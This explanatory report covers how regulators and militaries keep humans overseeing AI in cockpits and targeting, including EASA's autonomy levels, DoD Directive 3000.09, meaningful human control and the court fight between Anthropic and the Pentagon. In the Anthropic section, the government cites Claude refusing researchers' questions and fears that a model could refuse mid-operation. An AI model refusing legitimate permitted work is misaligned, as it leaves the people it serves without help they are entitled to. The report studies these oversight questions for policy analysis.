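The system reads the clearance back without waiting for a pilot's approval, which is a Level 2B feature. EASA generally classifies a whole system by the highest level any of its features reaches, and says a developer in doubt should choose the higher level. Yet the Boeing case study in the same paper classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that one or two higher-level features should not change the classification. A readback is a small task to hand over, particularly as the crew still confirm the route, but other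 developers could use the same argument for a larger one.

EASA found no compelling real example of Level 2 outside research, so its scientific committee's AI task force invented an example, a virtual co-pilot called Proxima. In the example, a single pilot loses the autopilot while approaching Frankfurt and has to fly by hand. Proxima handles the navigation, the radio and the failure, and uses cameras and sensors to check whether the pilot is overloaded or incapacitated. The pilot and Proxima can discuss the plan in ordinary speech and reassign tasks during the flight.

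The levels describe formal authority, so a pilot who accepts every suggested frequency without looking still has full authority, and the system remains at Level 1B. In its conference paper, EASA acknowledged that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

### What EASA asks for at each level

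EASA's demands grow as the AI takes on more authority:

| | Level 1 | Level 2A | Level 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How the AI reached its output | Also what the AI is doing and will do next | Also two-way communication, so that either side can revise the plan |
| Monitoring | User judges each output | User can check every decision | User and AI share a picture of the situation |
| Override | User can ignore the output | User can overrule any decision or action | User can step in on any action, but the AI makes some decisions first |
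| Training | Developer states the skills and training it assumes | Same; Boeing assumes roughly today's crew training | Same; Proxima's pilot would need extra training |

EASA asks developers to fit the timing and detail of an AI system's explanations to the person who needs them, and to have the system record data for accident investigators. A pilot close to the ground may have time for only a few words, while an investigator needs to reconstruct how the model behaved.

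Boeing's assumption about training may be optimistic, because the pilot's job changes from steering to watching. But taxiing usually takes minutes rather than hours, so the pilot's attention has less time to fade than in cruise.

Some requirements apply at every level the paper covers. Developers must involve representative users in the design and describe how people will work with the system, including when it performs badly. They must declare the system's operating conditions, detect when it leaves them and make sure the flight stays safe if it does. The model must also stop learning before approval.

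EASA also restricts the use of machine learning according to how much damage a failure could cause. It will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, only up to assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The limit for models that learn from unlabelled data is level D.

Level 3 is less settled. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge). According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. A person could intervene remotely after an alert, or an independent automated system could monitor it.

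The essay also describes a "net safety benefit" rule. If a developer shows that an AI makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance by one level, though not for the most catastrophic failures. This would partly address a complaint from supporters of automation that regulators consider the accidents a system might cause but ignore those it might prevent. But a developer could easily overestimate the net benefit by undercounting the accidents that crews already prevent.

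### From guidance to rules

EASA began formal rulemaking (task RMT.0742) with a proposal on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

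EASA's schedule for AI rules has slipped. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that the agency had once planned final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026 and for Level 3 by 2028. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, the agency's representative in South-East Asia, dates the current phase, which includes this rulemaking, from 2024 to 2027.

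How authorities treat AI tools on the ground may come to matter as much as their rules for the cockpit. For example, EASA (2025) is working with Lufthansa Group on a language model that helps people troubleshoot faults. EASA suggested in its conference paper that a tool might need no qualification of its own if people or other systems fully and independently verify its output. If staff rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that reflects the risk.

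The exemption is sensible in principle, but it gives an airline a reason to claim that its technicians check everything. It is safe only if the authority finds out whether they open the manual or just read the AI's answer.

### Handing over the decision to go around

When a landing looks unsafe, the crew should go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. EASA uses this decision to illustrate the boundary between Levels 1B and 2A. It is a reasonable candidate for AI because crews often get it wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, found that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, such as those flown too fast or too high, although airline rules require a go-around.

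Pilots have little time to decide whether to land. An airliner on a normal approach at 140 knots descends about 12 feet every second. From 200 feet, a common height for the final decision, it reaches the runway in about 16 seconds.

Suppose a camera system looks for vehicles on the runway. At Level 1A, it outlines a vehicle on the pilot's display. The developer has to show that the system finds vehicles reliably in the declared conditions and warns the pilot when fog or glare puts it outside those conditions. At Level 1B, the system recommends a go-around. It also needs to give a reason the pilot can understand at once, such as "vehicle on runway", and the developer has to consider what happens if pilots stop checking the runway themselves.

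At Level 2A the system raises the nose and adds thrust by itself. The pilot must be able to overrule it, but has little time to do so safely. At 140 knots the aircraft covers about 72 metres a second, so a pilot who takes five seconds to recognise a false alarm has used up 360 metres of runway. By then it will usually be safer to continue the unnecessary go-around. If the system instead carries on towards an occupied runway, the pilot has only seconds to notice. The developer therefore needs evidence that ordinary crews can notice this error in time when they are not expecting a failure.

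Level 2B would let the system decide whether the approach continues while the pilot deals with another problem, such as an engine warning. The pilot and the system would need to work from the same information about where the aircraft is and who is doing what, so the developer would have to test their communication as well as the camera. At Level 3A, the supervisor might be watching several flights from an office. If an alert comes in the last 200 feet and that person needs 20 seconds to understand it, the aircraft will already have landed, so for that part of the approach the system would in practice be at Level 3B.

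To compare the arrangements using invented figures, suppose that there is a vehicle on the runway in one landing in 100,000, that the AI misses one vehicle in 100, and that a pilot misses one in 20.

| Who is looking | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|
| Pilot only | 1 in 2 million landings |
| AI only | 1 in 10 million landings |
| Both, independently | 1 in 200 million landings |

The AI alone is five times better than the pilot alone, and the two together are 20 times better than the AI alone. The gain from adding the pilot shrinks if the same fog blinds both, and disappears if the pilot stops looking because the AI is usually right. If false alarms caused one unnecessary go-around in every 1,000 landings, and all of the FAA's roughly 45,000 daily flights carried the system, controllers would have to fit in about 45 extra go-arounds a day.

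EASA's limit on criticality could block this system before its AI level does. Landing on a vehicle could be catastrophic, so the system would normally need assurance level A, and EASA does not yet accept learned models at that level. The developer could argue that the classification should be less severe because the pilot will see the vehicle. Boeing relied on pilots similarly when it assessed MCAS, so a regulator should ask for test results before accepting that argument.

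### The FAA's tool, not a teammate

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than levels. The agency said it would work within existing aviation rules, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards. It would also match scrutiny to risk, so an airliner would face stricter demands than a small private aircraft.

The FAA separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can test a fixed model before it flies, but evidence about a changing model goes out of date. EASA insists on fixed models for the same reason.

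The FAA and EASA differ most over how to think about AI. The FAA's principles warn against personifying AI and call for treating it as a tool, for which designers and users remain responsible. EASA writes about human-AI teaming, and at Level 2B it imagines a system that negotiates with the pilot. The FAA's wording is a useful precaution, because people may trust a fluent "colleague" more than its record justifies. But designers still have to make sure the system keeps the pilot informed, even if they call it a tool. If software takes over the radio during an emergency, for example, the pilot needs to know what it has transmitted to the controller.

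EASA also asks for an ethics assessment that covers issues such as privacy and fairness, while the FAA's roadmap concentrates on safety. A manufacturer who wants American approval for a learned model has to meet the ordinary safety regulations, generally by agreeing with the FAA on how to do so for each project. This approach is flexible and avoids detailed rules for technology that may soon change, but it makes it harder for other companies and the public to see what the FAA accepted and why.

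### One standard for both sides of the Atlantic

Both agencies are counting on the delayed machine-learning standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, now due on 31 December. EASA said in its concept paper that it would use the standard to complete its own advice on how to comply.

Conventional software assurance follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, making a W. The developer first confirms that the data are correct and cover the declared conditions, then trains the model and tests it on examples it has not seen. After installing the model on the aircraft's computer, the developer checks that it still performs as required. A lack of dusk pictures in the runway camera's data would be a fault, much as a missing line would be in ordinary code.

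Even a finished standard would not provide a route to approval for Proxima, because the draft stops at level C. Publication alone also wouldn't give anyone permission to fly such a model, because each authority would still have to accept the standard as a way of meeting its rules.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. They should remain aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

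Most of the Act does not apply directly to products that EU aviation law covers. Instead, Article 108 changes aviation law so that the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes rules on AI safety components in aircraft, air traffic management and drones. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response to those requirements, and hopes that the same framework can later be used in other parts of aviation.

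Article 14 will therefore apply to cockpit systems through EASA's rules. Meanwhile, a manufacturer must follow existing aviation law and any special conditions that EASA sets for its project. However, the Act applies directly to an airline that uses AI to select job applicants, because recruitment software is classed as high-risk under the Act.

According to mefby, EASA intends both forms of oversight in its draft to satisfy Article 14. It is unclear how Level 3B could do so, because Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons and Level 3B's overseer is automated. EASA might argue that people oversee the operation by designing and auditing the overseer, or that it need only take the article into account. Either argument would weaken the article considerably, since the abilities it lists are those of someone who can act while the system is running.

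### A test with one pilot fewer

EASA has also paid for a study of two ways for airlines to fly with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, and both are present for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on the flight deck throughout. EASA said it was looking into these because of advances in technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. An airline could save one or two salaries on each long flight, which would otherwise carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns to rest.

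The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, had to find out whether these flights could be at least as safe as today's. They drew up a risk assessment and ran simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on the experiments, which examined pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions in normal cruise and after failures.

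The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that equivalent safety for reduced crews in cruise "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) lists workload, health monitoring and emergency response among the concerns.

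Aviation doctors have long used a rough limit of 1 per cent a year for a pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation, which is about one in a million hours. Only about a tenth of flying time is critical, and the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in perhaps one critical case in 100. Multiplying these three figures gives one accident in a billion hours. If a pilot flew alone and nothing could take over, every incapacitation would be fatal, and the accident rate would be 1,000 times higher.

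During extended minimum-crew operations the risk would lie somewhere between the two, because there is a second pilot to wake. Someone or something would first have to notice that the pilot at the controls was unconscious. The second pilot would then have to work out what was happening, as the captain of Air France 447 had to when he came back from his rest.

The study found that nobody can yet show that reduced crews are as safe as full crews, which is enough for a regulator to refuse them, although it does not prove that they are less safe. It is also a limited test of AI. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the researchers took current cockpit design as their reference. They therefore tested the effect of removing a pilot from today's cockpit without adding a system like Proxima to do that pilot's work.

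EASA paused its work on single-pilot airliners and called for more research and new cockpit technology. AFM attributes the pause to safety concerns and strong opposition from pilots' unions. In January 2025, before the final report appeared, EASA had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). It planned to study "smart cockpit" equipment that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. In its first AI roadmap, EASA had drawn on industry's expectations to forecast single-pilot airliners by 2030 and fully autonomous ones by 2035.

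### Pilots and manufacturers

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) want AI to support pilots and never replace them. Their *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* argues that an AI should only present options, along with how it chose them and how confident it is. The pilot should decide which option to take, if any, and start the action. They also reject "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can trace.

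These demands would permit Level 1 but little of Level 2, because a Level 2 system can start an action itself. They are also stricter than EASA's on transparency. EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to fully explain a model, and wants them to limit the remaining risk by other means. If authorities applied the associations' rule literally, they would have to refuse most neural networks, including one in a runway camera that was better than pilots at spotting vehicles.

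Under EASA's scheme, a pilot at Level 2B has only partial authority but remains accountable for the flight. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA reasonably warn that pilots who share authority with an AI may make choices that protect them from blame instead of the safest ones. For instance, a pilot who doubts the AI's decision to continue an approach might not overrule it because that would be harder to defend afterwards. The associations want an AI to have no more authority or liability than any other aircraft system, which is close to the FAA's view of AI as a tool.

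Both sides have money at stake. Fewer pilots per flight would mean fewer jobs for the associations' members, while manufacturers could sell aircraft that cost less to crew. The ECA says that safety has tended to suffer when economic gain was the main goal. That is a fair reason to examine the manufacturers' claims closely, but the ECA's claims should get the same scrutiny.

Part of the manufacturers' case does not depend on removing pilots. Boeing expects auto-taxi, with two pilots still on board, to give crews a better view of their surroundings and reduce the workload of pilots and ground controllers. Airbus will probably continue researching single-pilot flying, according to AFM. The strongest safety argument for giving a machine authority is that it can act when no human can. In 2005, both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 lost consciousness after the cabin failed to pressurise. The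 aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

Airbus has since given the A350 a function that starts an emergency descent if cabin pressure is lost and the crew do not react. It uses conventional automation, so the associations' paper on AI does not cover it. But an AI that did the same job would break their rule that a pilot must start every action, because it would start the descent when the pilots could not.

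## What do armed forces and AI suppliers require?

Armed forces approve their own weapons under rules they write themselves, whereas an airline needs an outside regulator's approval before it can fly with a new cockpit system. AI suppliers can add conditions, and in 2026 the American government and Anthropic, Claude's developer, faced each other in court over two such conditions.

In a hypothetical case, software nominates 40 buildings as targets on the first night of a war. An intelligence analyst has an hour to review them, or 90 seconds each. For every building she sees a photograph, a label such as "ammunition store" and a confidence score, and she can approve or reject it. One building labelled an ammunition store became a clinic two years ago, but its photograph is three years old. A rule would help her only if it covered this software and required someone to give her newer evidence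 or more time.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but the group must be specific, such as a particular formation of tanks. A missile instructed to engage any tank of a certain model would count as autonomous because that instruction is too general.

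The directive bans neither kind of weapon and does not require a person in the loop. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this point before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Officials still use the phrase "in the loop" to describe American practice. In June 2026 one said that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story.

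Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the wording on human judgement ambiguous. The government has defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. This is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship from a missile has less time to decide than a planner choosing a bridge to bomb next week. But the word also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to say that a weapon violates the rule.

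Many autonomous weapons need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

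| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it selects | Yes |
| Missile that attacks only the target an operator selected | No |
| Supervised defence of a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack, aimed at equipment | No |
| Autonomous jammer used against equipment without lethal force | No |
| Cyber weapon or mine | Directive does not apply |

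Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify for the defensive exemption, although both have fired at the wrong aircraft. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing standards.

Those standards require testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Its display must make clear what it is doing and how to switch it off. Before approving it for use, the senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

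However, the directive contains no figure like aviation's one in a billion. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials have avoided saying which weapons have gone through the senior review, so the public cannot see how they apply the directive.

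### How targeting software can avoid the review

The analyst's software can fall outside the senior review even if it is part of a weapon. The directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The definition specifically allows software to find possible targets, show them to the operator and prioritise the selected ones. The military would have to test the weapon and train its operators, but the senior officials would not review it.

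The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could argue that it does not apply to software that runs on a computer at headquarters and sends targets to many units.

The analyst's approval counts as a human selection whether she looks at the clinic for 90 seconds or 90 minutes. If the software sent the same 40 locations straight to missiles, senior officials would normally have to approve the arrangement twice. Having an analyst review the locations first avoids this requirement, even if she approves all of them.

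CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software-driven kill chain, the process from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the definitions.

A review of all software that helps people choose targets would include maps, translation programs and spreadsheets, more than three senior officials could examine carefully. A review limited to software that nominates or ranks targets would be more practical and would still cover the analyst's software. Without such a review, she still has some protection, because the laws of war apply to every strike and the Pentagon's principles say that its AI should be reliable and traceable. But nobody has to check before the war whether 90 seconds is enough.

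### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect AI, and sought to give troops the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its main projects applies AI agents to battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

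On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this fast, but the short deadline is harder to defend. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) addressed the gap in the directive by asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by weapons.

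The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV, the document predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which can be true alongside the doctrine because the doctrine was describing the future.

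At present, if the analyst runs out of time before reaching the clinic, nobody attacks it. If the AI initiated strikes while she monitored them, the strike would go ahead when she ran out of time.

### Who has to do what in Britain, NATO and the EU

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. They apply to AI across the ministry's work, including software that only gives advice. Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upwards. British policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

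NATO's members adopted six principles for using AI in defence in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They promised clear human responsibility for AI, but each government decides who is responsible. A government could keep that promise by making the analyst responsible for the clinic without giving her a newer photograph.

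The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is guidance rather than law. Its annex on human factors tells a story about a drone operator whose battalion is outnumbered and whose enemy is jamming radio signals. Her drone can finish an attack by itself if she loses contact, but it cannot tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones because both sides use similar equipment. She therefore keeps the autonomous mode off when flying it over her own troops.

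When enemy armoured vehicles appear, she has to choose between steering by hand and turning on the autonomous mode. Jamming may cut the signal if she steers by hand, as has just happened to a colleague, but the dust around the vehicles may confuse the AI. She turns on the autonomous mode and confirms the target, and a teammate checks that no friendly forces are near. The video cuts out when her drone is several hundred metres from the vehicle. The teammate then sees on another drone's camera that the attack worked.

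Once the signal is lost, she cannot call off the attack. Commanders therefore have to settle the rules of engagement beforehand, which the agency calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach. The agency also wants the drone to tell her how likely it is to hit the target in the current conditions. Her training should cover what the drone does if it loses the target, including whether it might choose another. The story is a teaching example with a fortunate ending, so it is not evidence that the method works, but it raises practical questions that the broader principles leave out.

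| Rules | Who has to act | What this means for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials review many autonomous weapons; each service tests weapons and trains operators | Possibly nothing, if her software is not a weapon |
| JSP 936 | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each defence organisation | An official oversees how her organisation manages the software's risks |
| NATO principles | Member governments | Someone is responsible, but it could be her |
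| European Defence Agency guidance | Mainly designers, trainers and commanders | She should learn when old photographs make the software unreliable |

JSP 936 would help her most because it covers her software and gives a particular official a duty before the war starts. That official would still have to ask how many errors analysts catch in 90 seconds.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer another standard, meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

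*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The commander's reason for attacking the ammunition store disappeared when the building became a clinic. A targeting process that tracked that reason would have removed the building from the list. If the process relies on a three-year-old photograph, the building stays on the list, so tracking fails even though a person approves every target. Tracking can also succeed without approval. The F-16's ground-collision system acts without it, but does what almost any pilot would want when the ground is seconds away.

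*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The analyst knows that she is responsible, but not how the age of a photograph affects the confidence score. The engineer who built the score knows this, but does not know that analysts are clearing 40 targets an hour. The commander knows that they are rushing, but has never seen the software's error rates. None of the three understood enough to answer for the clinic. One officer who knew the error rates and had the authority to slow the list down could satisfy the condition.

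The standard does not specify how much that officer must understand. No commander knows every line of code in a missile, so in practice both conditions are matters of degree.

The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". It argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that what matters is whether a weapon carries out the commander's intention, and that more manual control can make this less likely. A homing missile, for example, is more likely to hit the intended target than an unguided bomb, even though the pilot cannot steer it after launch. "Control" could also mean that someone must be able to intervene during the attack, which would rule out drones that have to keep working when the enemy jams their signal.

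A requirement for "judgment" is weak because it can be met long before the attack. A commander might judge in the morning that an area contains only enemy vehicles, and a bus could drive into it in the afternoon. The analyst also exercises judgement of a sort when she approves the clinic. The tracking condition gives a clearer answer in her case because it depends on whether the change in the building affected the list.

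### The UN talks

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the terms the two camps prefer. It also includes operator training and measures to reduce automation bias.

The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies or selects targets and engages them without human intervention. An analyst who approves each target is intervening, so the draft would probably not cover her software. States would then have to protect the supervisors of autonomous weapons from automation bias, but not the people whose whole job is to approve an AI's suggestions. The 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI is better on this point because it says that people who use military AI or approve its use should have training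 that reduces the risk of automation bias, but it is not binding.

Most governments want to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The Secretary-General had called for a treaty by 2026. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, and no treaty is in force as the year ends. Even if the conference agreed to negotiate one, governments would still need to draft, sign and ratify it.

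### What AI companies allow

AI companies can restrict military use by contract or by training a model to refuse. Several have relaxed their rules. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew a pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year later.

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the Pentagon could not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. It also said the contract was tied to the policies in force at the time, so later changes would not weaken this limit. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement, so the limit may rule out very little.

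Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have helped the analyst. She approves each target, so the weapons are not fully autonomous. Claude was reportedly used in Maven during the Iran war, while the dispute was going on, and the company's stated limits did not forbid that kind of use.

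### The case against Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate its operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about who should decide how the military uses AI.

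On 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts as a supply-chain risk, using two different laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions and the courts split:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
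| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the ban | Ban remains in force |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling rather than rejecting it, because the second law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The two courts differed, however, over motive. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the California judge found "unlawful retaliation".

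The government's best argument is about dependability. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found the fear reasonable and held that the law does not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

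The evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government gave up its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, both of which apply to almost any AI supplier. The Pentagon had also failed to follow the procedures the law requires before a ban, but the court treated this as a harmless error.

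A military that doubts a product can normally just stop buying it. The ban also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to Mondaq, in practice those companies have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

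Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government, but that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

If the ruling stands, it will affect other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Under NSPM-11, officials must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A company that wants to limit military use of its AI now has to weigh the risk of losing all defence work, so the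 government's own rules matter more.

### What manufacturers publish

Aerospace and defence manufacturers mostly publish principles for AI. Thales, a French company that makes radars and avionics, promises AI that is transparent, understandable and ethical. A customer could not easily test whether a system meets that promise.

Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, went into more detail in its Aletheia Framework in 2020. The framework combines a 32-point checklist on the effects and governance of an AI system with a series of checks on the system's output. One of these checks compares the output with an independent source, which would have revealed the clinic if the source was newer than the photograph.

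In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, set up an expert forum on the responsible use of technology in a planned European combat aircraft programme. The forum has used a demonstrator to examine how AI might help operators recognise targets. This research is closer to the analyst's work than a list of values is, but it does not bind Airbus on what it sells.

Customers can impose firmer duties on manufacturers, as the Pentagon has done for software. Its instruction on software development took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models they used.

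Human approval of code can become a formality too, but the instruction requires security testing and specifies what reviewers must look for, including logical errors and safety problems. Under a similar rule for targets, each nomination would count as unverified until someone had compared it with recent evidence the software had not used. The analyst could not do that for 40 buildings in an hour, so her commander would have to give her more time, find more analysts or attack fewer targets that night.

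## What do practitioners say in surveys?

The Pentagon can require developers to record which AI models they used, but the record depends on developers admitting that they used one. Molex's *AI in Aerospace and Defense Engineering* reports that in the summer of 2025, 79 per cent of engineers at aerospace and defence companies without approved AI tools said they were using AI anyway. Surveys can show what people do with AI at work, what they expect of it and what worries them, but not whether it is safe, because a pilot may distrust a safe system or trust an unsafe one.

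### Eight imagined situations

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey that EASA closed in January 2024 and published in September 2025. The 231 respondents all worked in aviation and had some connection to AI. EASA found them through its AI network and online channels. Most had more than ten years' experience. About 80 per cent worked in industry and 17 per cent for national aviation authorities.

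Respondents read eight short scenarios that put them in the place of someone working with AI or affected by it. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The average across all the scenarios was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint.

| Scenario | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| AI controller works with a human planner | 4.71 |
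| AI assigns airline crew to flights | 4.56 |
| AI supports a pilot in a go-around | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| AI assists with maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's body for signs of overload | 4.18 |
| Controllers take over when their AI fails | 3.62 |

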